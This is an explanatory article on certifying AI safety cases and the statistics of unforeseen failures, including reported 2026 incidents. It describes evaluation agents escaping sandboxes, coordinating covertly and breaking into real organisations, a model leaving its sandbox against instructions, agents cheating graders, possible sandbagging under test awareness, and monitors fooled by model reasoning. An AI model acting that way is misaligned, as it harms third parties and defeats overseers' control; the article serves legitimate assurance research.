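# Certification and third-party assurance of AI safety cases when not every failure can be foreseen

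## What is an AI safety case, and which failures can its assessors fail to foresee?

A safety case is an organised set of reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades, and AI developers have begun to write them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The developer usually writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator relies on it when deciding whether the system may go ahead. Reviewing a case is harder for AI because nobody can yet list all the ways a frontier model may fail. A reviewer who accepts the argument is therefore partly vouching for a list of failures that everyone involved knows is incomplete.

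*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four parts of the definition: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the safety requirements that the system has to meet, and the top-level claim is that the system meets them. The argument connects that claim to the evidence. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds: which version of the model is used, who may use it, and which safeguards are switched on. A safety case differs from an ordinary test report in two ways. Its author has to show that the system is safe enough, whereas a test report only records that somebody ran certain tests. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so readers should presume the system unsafe until someone has argued convincingly otherwise.

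Assurance is the work of giving other people justified confidence in a claim about a system, and a safety case is one tool for it. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks of its models, and it may contain a safety case without calling it one. A third party is an assessor who is neither the developer nor its customer. A certificate is an assessor's formal statement that something meets stated criteria, and a seal is a short public mark, such as a logo, showing that an assessor has issued a certificate. Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent to issue certificates. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong. An unforeseen failure is one that was not on the assessors' list of failure modes, or that their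 tests could not reveal.

### From oil platforms to training runs

Safety cases developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where assurance used to mean checking that a design followed the rules for that kind of product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, Buhl and colleagues write, critics objected that rule-following gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. The defence and aerospace industries adopted it, followed later by the autonomous vehicle industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) starts its discussion of frontier AI from the same general idea, that a safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in the context where people will use it.

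Safety cases have spread despite uncertainty about how well they work. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, which is unsurprising because the absence of rare disasters is hard to measure. They cite critics who say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. Most practitioners nevertheless consider safety cases effective.

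The practice is recent and uneven among AI companies. Google DeepMind has written an inability case, an argument that a model cannot do a certain harmful thing, and outsiders have since reviewed it. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In that edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low".

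In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case for training new frontier models, rather than waiting until release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it far ahead of current practice, provided that OpenAI carried out all of it. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It also said that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

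### A small safety case, taken apart

The simplest kind of AI safety case is based on a model's inability to cause harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents one for cyberattacks. The table gives a simplified version for a developer who wants to offer a model through an online service. The defeater in the last row was added here as an illustration.

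| Part of the case | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Offered through this service, the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. |
| Risk model | A technical non-expert uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure with the skill of a trained beginner. |
| Argument | A model that cannot do practice exercises in finding software weaknesses cannot give that help against real targets. |
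| Evidence | On a set of such exercises the model scored no higher than trained beginners. |
| Defeater | The testers gave the model poor tools, so its score understates what a determined user could get out of it. |

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the case might not hold. The developer can answer this defeater by repeating the tests with better tools. If some doubt remains and the people responsible knowingly accept it, it is called residual doubt.

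The argument in the example uses two kinds of step, and each depends on assumptions. In the first, which Goemans and colleagues call decomposition, the author breaks a broad claim about cyber risk into claims about particular risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. This works only if the list of risk models covers the relevant risks, and if risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable in total. In the second, substitution, the author replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, which works only if the test resembles the world. Goemans and colleagues write each assumption into the case as a side-claim so that a reviewer can see and challenge it.

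Goemans and colleagues also reduce the number of risk models that need testing. The developer picks the easiest ones, those that demand the least skill, and argues that an AI model that fails at these will fail at anything harder. This is sensible, but it protects against unlisted harms only if they require at least as much of the tested skill as the listed ones. Goemans and colleagues concede that a developer may be unable to foresee the relevant risk models for attacks unlike any known before. Without test results for such attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the case, and evidence that the developer would respond effectively. When they wrote, in 2024, no release of a language model had led to a novel cyberattack, and they treated the prospect as speculative.

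The top-level claim depends heavily on what "unacceptable" means. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills a thousand people would be unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues refuse to give a number because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI, and printing one would suggest rigour that does not exist. Their position is easier to defend on present evidence, but it leaves both the reviewer and the developer more room for interpretation.

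Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that both assumptions are weaker for AI than for older industries such as power generation. Engineers in those industries start from a precise specification. They can search for hazards systematically, for example with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They can also mostly count on the same input giving the same output. AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour then shifts with the wording of a request, with further training and with the software around it. Developers therefore keep adding to the list of failure modes, and any safety case reflects the list only as it stood at one point in time.

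### What two developers assumed in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws. The model that mattered most was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure raw ability, and relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model's code can reach. From 11 July the agents (models working on their own with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

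OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct what the company had taken for granted. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws in a software service they could reach from inside it. OpenAI expected agents on separate exercises to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, by the count of the evaluation organisation METR (2026). When agent activity knocked out the same service in early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it and thought they had dealt with the problem. By 8 July the agents had regained both their internet access and their message board. OpenAI had also invested heavily in automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these evaluations. The company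 now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring for the kind of behaviour involved in the incident.

Whether all this was unforeseen depends on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI confirms that one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people leading the response on 5 July did not know of the board or grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. According to The Stack's second-hand account of a Financial Times report, OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could end in a runaway hacking incident.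 An outside assessor who had interviewed the July response team about containment could have received an honest but wrong answer.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The evaluation firm Irregular had built the exercises, each of which asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed gave it access. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5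 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic's own search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which in August turned out to contain a fourth incident, dating from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no other incident of comparable severity. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, in its company-wide security drive that spring.

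At both companies, the damage came from the tests that supply the evidence for inability cases. A safety case for release would probably have missed it, because it covers customers using a model with its safeguards on. OpenAI later found that its production software and standing instructions could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A certificate for the released product could have remained accurate throughout July.

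### The failure nobody listed

If a safety case breaks risk down into a list of failure modes, a missing entry undermines the argument even when every listed risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example involving a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, a researcher's exercise told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace. The public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the result publicly.

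Earlier models had stopped at that point, so no one had thought to test for such persistence. OpenAI's controls also checked actions one at a time, but this model could combine steps that each looked acceptable into an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, and restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," and its remedy is to release a model to a few users first and watch closely. Limited release did expose this failure, which resulted in an unwanted post on a public site. But this approach depends on the first occurrence of a failure doing little harm, which was not the case for Hugging Face.

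OpenAI believes that the agents who used the message board learned to cooperate from training in which it had deliberately let them work together, and then also cooperated in settings where it had not deliberately allowed this. An assessor who lists the ways one agent can fail would miss what a thousand agents may do with a shared message board.

### The listed failure that the test measured badly

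Anthropic's incidents look different on this point because its system cards had already described the two faults that it blames in a later assessment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and the other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. One model had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how severe these faults could become, because the company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

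OpenAI and Anthropic had both carefully measured what their models could do with a hard problem, but they had far poorer measurements of what a model does with a problem it cannot legitimately solve. ExploitGym has 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the Hugging Face incident, 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Two of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere after they failed to reach the fictional target.

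Bad measurement also affected the investigation. On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, largely because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It has since withdrawn that interpretation and says it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from its statements. The new interpretation rests on a closer study of the models' written reasoning, on analyses of their internal activations, which gave only weak hints, and on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

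If a reviewer's instrument takes a model's account of its situation as input, a mistake in that account can mislead the instrument as well. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated, as the model had.

### The failure a model does not show because it recognises the test

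Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. If a developer argues that a model is incapable of causing serious harm (an inability case), the model may have scored low on purpose. If the developer argues that the model is trustworthy, it may behave well only while it is observed. When either happens, the model's behaviour in the test cannot stand in for its behaviour in deployment, and assessors cannot tell this from the results, which look the same as they would if the developer's claim were true.

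The July incidents are not a clean example of this difficulty. In one respect they are the reverse, since Anthropic's models were acting on the real internet while writing that they were in an exercise. The follow-up work is a better example. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in such behaviour in roughly 30 per cent. In the replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is unclear whether they would do the same on real systems or were playing along with what they took for a game, and Anthropic says it is cautious about how far the results carry over. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside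 observer would see its answers, so what a model says about its own conduct can depend on who it thinks will read it.

Knowing about a test can make an AI behave worse as well as better. Some of OpenAI's agents found the published paper and code for ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check both their answer and how they had obtained it. Most already had the answer from cheating, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy this imagined check. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra attacks gained the agents nothing, and a tester who looked only at the scores would not have noticed them.

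On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes a "realism win rate", which measures how easily one can tell the transcripts of an automated audit from those of real use, and tests whether giving the auditor real deployment resources makes the audit more realistic. A reviewer could ask for this score, which would be more definite than the developer's word that the tests were realistic, though a good score would not prove that the model had failed to notice the test.

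### The failure that arrives after the assessment

An assessor examines one version of a system in one setting, and both change. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, plus a set amount of further training, after which the developer has to write a new case. That is workable for a developer who controls the model, but many organisations build on someone else's. Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders. If such a system runs on a supplier's model, the supplier can update the model without notice, and the agency is then using a version that nobody has assessed.

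This failure can also occur, less obviously, when the assessed part stays the same. When earlier OpenAI models reached the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and reported back to the user. A successor kept looking for a way around those limits. Once OpenAI put this more persistent model in the sandbox, any confidence in the sandbox that it had drawn from the earlier models' behaviour was no longer justified, even if the sandbox's code had not changed.

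A model may also be used outside the assessed setting, either from the start or as its use changes. Anthropic has run filters to block help with biological weapons on its deployed models since May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not cover conversations with contractors until April 2026. An argument that cites a safeguard applies only to the uses the safeguard covers, and a reviewer who reads the document without tracing the channels of use cannot tell which uses those are.

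Repairing a system also changes it. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems, barred internet access for frontier training and resumed that training on 1 October. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Anthropic has added tests for the incidents it suffered and says that other gaps in its test suite probably remain. An assessor who approves such a system is working from an incomplete list of failures and cannot say which ones are missing.

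## How much does a clean test record say about failures nobody has seen?

Many claims in an AI safety case rest on tests in which nothing went wrong. Statisticians can calculate how much evidence such a record provides if the tests meet certain conditions. Even then, the evidence is weaker than most people expect, and most of these conditions don't hold for AI models.

### What zero failures rule out

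Suppose a model has a fixed but unknown probability p of failing on each use, and testers run it n times. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the largest value they cannot rule out, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large.

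After 10,000 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. If people use the model 10 million times a day, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
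| 3 billion | one in a billion | one every 100 days |

These are ceilings, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But a model that fails 1,000 times a day at this level of use would still have more than a one-in-three chance of passing 10,000 test runs in a row. The formula also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the ceiling doubles to 6/n.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

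Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) translates this into about one failure per billion hours. With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has a roughly even chance of running for another n hours without one. Testers would need about a billion failure-free hours, or 115,000 years, to support the claim. With 1,000 copies running at once, they would still need more than a century.

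In the early 1990s Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined possible ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, also turned out to need far too much testing. Another idea was to have several teams write the same program separately, so that one version could compensate when another failed. That works very well if the versions fail independently, but no practical experiment can show that they do at such low failure rates. A developer who multiplies together the failure rates of a model's training, its filters and its monitors also assumes that they fail independently. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that this assumption can be wrong, since the model's mistaken reasoning about its surroundings would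 also have misled the monitors that read it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-reliable software in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recognises that probabilistic testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, but still highly recommends it for software in its most demanding safety class.

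Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case used a threshold of one catastrophe in ten million years. By the 3/n formula, a developer would need 30 million clean years of operation to support a claim that its system meets that threshold. Most of the evidence for any claim that strong has to come from something other than a test record.

### How much of the list is still missing

The 3/n ceiling applies to one kind of failure, or to all failures lumped together. An assessor with an incomplete list of failure modes also needs to know how likely the next session is to show one that nobody has seen. The statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. In Good's example, a naturalist who has caught n animals wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species caught exactly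 once, divided by n.

Suppose testers have run 10,000 sessions, each showing at most one failure mode, and 12 failure modes have turned up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next session will show a new failure mode is 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. This is the chance that a session picked at random from the 10,000 shows a failure mode absent from the other 9,999, since only 12 sessions do. The next session will be compared with 10,000 others instead of 9,999, so its chance of showing a new failure mode should be almost the same. At 10 million uses a day, users would at first meet about 12,000 failures a day of kinds that the testers never saw.

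This figure is four times the upper limit that 10,000 clean runs would give, but the two do not conflict. Any one failure mode that testers looked for and never saw probably has a rate below 0.03 per cent. Good-Turing estimates the combined rate of all such failure modes, and there may be a great many of them.

The estimate measures the frequency of unseen failures, not their severity. The 12 rare failure modes could all be formatting errors while the next one gives a stranger access to a hospital's records, or the reverse. The estimate also depends on how the testers categorize failures. Splitting "gave false information" into twenty narrower categories raises it, because more categories will have appeared only once, and merging categories lowers it. An assessor should therefore fix the categories before looking at the results, particularly when the developer would prefer a low number. If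 no failure mode has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, but this doesn't prove that the list is complete.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach to the same question in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They audited a sample of about 700,000 responses that GPT-5.4 had given to ChatGPT users and found no new types of misalignment. They assumed that at most ten new types existed, and that the audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Under those assumptions, the audit had a 95 per cent chance of catching every new type that occurred in at least 0.00286 per cent of responses, about one in 35,000.

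Their threshold is roughly 20/n, rather than the 3/n the simple formula would give, because it requires ten sightings and guards against ten types at once. A single type just under the threshold could still occur about 286 times in 10 million responses. There is little evidence that the audit detects new types. Williams and colleagues had one success, in a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, where the audit detected "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That behaviour was fairly common, so it was an easy case.

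### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety case can state a very low failure probability and still deserve little confidence, because the argument behind the number may contain a mistake. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright calculated the effect of such doubt in 2007. Suppose an assessor has doubt x about the claim that the failure probability is below y. The claim is right with probability 1 − x, in which case the failure probability is at most y. Otherwise, in the worst case, the system is certain to fail. The worst-case failure probability is therefore x + (1 − x)y, or x + y − xy.

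With x at 1 per cent and y at 0.01 per cent, the worst-case probability of failure is about 1.01 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the assessor's doubt about the argument. Reducing y to one in a billion would barely change the total. To reduce the total to 0.1 per cent without changing y, the assessor would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the argument.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made a more general version of this point in 2010, about assurances that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. If a physicist calculates the odds of disaster as one in a billion, the chance that the underlying theory or model is flawed is probably much larger, and most of the real risk then comes from that possibility.

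The worst case is pessimistic, because a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion and few mistakes in a safety case would make failure certain. An assessor who believes that a flawed argument would lead to failure only one time in ten can replace x with x/10. But the assessor needs a reason for that belief, and that reason is also open to doubt.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate x for a small part of an AI safety case, a seven-component fragment of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. If all seven components must hold and doubts about them are independent, the assessor multiplies the confidence in each, so 95 per cent confidence in the whole requires about 99.3 per cent in every component. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be very hard to reach where a component depends on a judgement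 about the future. A developer could raise confidence by finding several separate arguments for the same claim, so that the case would still hold if one failed. Without them, even a case of this size that reached 95 per cent confidence would leave 5 per cent doubt, far more than any failure rate a developer would want to publish.

Aviation offers some evidence that such doubt belongs with the requirements software is tested against. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to requirements that left out or misjudged a hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. Testing the software more thoroughly against the same requirements would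 not have revealed that omission.

### Updating the doubt after failure-free operation

Failure-free operation can reduce x, and conservative Bayesian inference is the method for calculating by how much. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts by describing how plausible every possible failure rate is, then revises that description as results come in. Few assessors can honestly supply such a full description. In the conservative version, the assessor instead makes one or two statements they are willing to defend, such as "I am 99 per cent sure that the failure probability is below 0.01 per cent". The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with those statements.

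In the example above, the method gives a worst-case probability of failure on the next use of 1.01 per cent before any testing. This falls to about 0.014 per cent after 100 clean runs and to just above 0.01 per cent after 10,000. It falls so quickly because the starting figure was calculated as if a wrong argument meant certain failure, and a system that always fails cannot pass 100 runs. The reduction is only valid if the flaw in the argument would show up in the tests.

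Bloomfield and Rushby describe the method for conventional software. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system contains no relevant faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. A manufacturer that needs confidence for 100,000 hours in the first year of service, when few copies are in use, therefore has to test for only 10,000. Each year's failure-free operation then supports the claim for the next. This procedure is known as bootstrapping.

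Most of the confidence in this example comes from the engineers' starting belief. Under the least favourable assumptions, the clean test record raises the probability of surviving the next 10n hours only from 95 per cent to about 96 per cent. An assessor who started out considering every failure rate equally plausible would put that probability at only 9 per cent after the same record.

For an aircraft, assessors can justify the 95 per cent because engineers can explain how the system works and reviewers can check each step from hazard to code. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the method may not apply to AI systems, because nobody understands a trained network in that way. An assessor could still give a number, but it would be an opinion about the model, and the clean runs would add little support for it.

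They prefer to trust the AI component as little as possible and have a simpler, conventionally engineered "guard" enforce the limits, since engineers can understand and test the guard. OpenAI's sandboxes did roughly this job in July 2026, and agents got out through software flaws that nobody knew about. Assessors still have to check the guard, though they have better tools for that than for checking the AI component.

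### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

Testers can estimate the risk of a rare failure before seeing one by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing it, then extrapolating. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, developed mostly at Anthropic. The method uses a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will respond to it with a specified bad behaviour. Two prompts may both look safe when tried once, even if one produces the behaviour once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a million.

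The tester converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and ranks the prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The tester fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

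Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 and underestimated the danger in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line.

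These are good results for a hard problem, but the experimental conditions favoured the forecasts. Test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. In most of the experiments, the behaviour was a single fixed sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller trial that counted any response containing a key term, the forecast was right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

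Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on messages marked as toxic that people had sent to a chatbot. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to make a forecast for 2,050 others, and it was about 60 times too low.

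They identify two assumptions that can fail. The highest scores may not continue in a straight line, and the small sample may lack a rare kind of prompt that the large one contains. No forecaster can correct for the missing kind if common prompts carry little information about it. They also found that the usual way of fitting the line tends to push forecasts upwards when there are only ten points. This bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw so few underestimates, but an assessor should not count on it as a safety margin.

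Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. On small models and artificial tasks, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. But the developer is then training on the same measurement the assessor uses, so the model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer. They recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

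### Making rare outputs easier to observe

The same prompt can also produce different responses on different attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A benchmark that tests each request once would miss nearly all of these requests.

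Asking every question 10,000 times is impractical, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, collected those answers, and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates how often the original would produce harmful answers. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could detect rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95 per cent of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

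Researchers have since proposed alternatives. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end badly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only to send prompts and read responses. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, their prompts come from an artificial mathematical distribution, and they warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of what users will encounter. They also measured only mild behaviours, namely excessively long responses and, for the open models, repetitive ones.

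An estimate of zero can result from a failed search as well as from a safe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the target is very rare, importance sampling over prompts often finds no prompt that triggers it, so the estimate is zero. Generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour is also difficult. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that do this, no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples and training a copy of the model on them.

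All these methods start with a behaviour that somebody has named and can recognise. They can estimate how often it happens even if it never appeared in testing, for example about once in a million responses. This is real progress for known failure modes, but the methods cannot identify new ones.

### Trials that resemble real use

Every formula so far treats test runs as a fair sample of what users will do. Most AI evaluations instead use prompts written or selected to be difficult. A clean record on difficult prompts may be more reassuring than one on ordinary prompts, but 3/n no longer gives the failure rate in use.

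Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by taking real conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removing the last response and having the new model write it. They counted misbehaviour in the new responses to predict its rate after release, then compared the prediction with the real rate. Across three GPT-5-series models and 20 categories of misbehaviour, predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's existing test of deliberately difficult prompts covers only nine of the categories, all of them disallowed content such as hate or harassment. In those nine, the method correctly predicted the direction of 92 per cent of such changes, compared with 54 per cent for the existing test.

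For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, the method did not beat the naive forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, largely because many rates had barely changed. The study of ChatGPT also left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and programmers using OpenAI's interface. A separate experiment on OpenAI's internal coding agent used another model to imitate the responses of software tools, and a GPT-5.4-based judge could not tell the resulting runs from real ones. Even so, old conversations are a poor guide to what people will ask of a model with new abilities.

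An outside assessor usually has no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to detect a large change in how often a common failure occurs, at least for a chatbot. The method does not help with rare failures, because one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

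### Independent runs of an unchanging system

Ten thousand test runs often amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent trials. If testers ask 100 questions 100 times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the question, the runs are closer to 100 trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Small changes of wording can also greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase their harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The lower figure is far too small to check by repeated sampling, but the increase is hard to dismiss as noise.

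Failures in deployed systems can also depend on one another. When roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board in July 2026, one agent's discovery became available to the others. Even an accurate average failure rate per run would not have been enough for an assessor to estimate how many agents might fail together.

The formulas also apply only if the system stays the same. Bootstrapping relies on years of operation by one design, but OpenAI released the four successive models that Williams and colleagues studied between August 2025 and March 2026. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to argue each time that the old record still applies. A single model's behaviour can also change. In the typical category, misbehaviour varied more during one model's period of use than between that model and the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may account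 for some of this.

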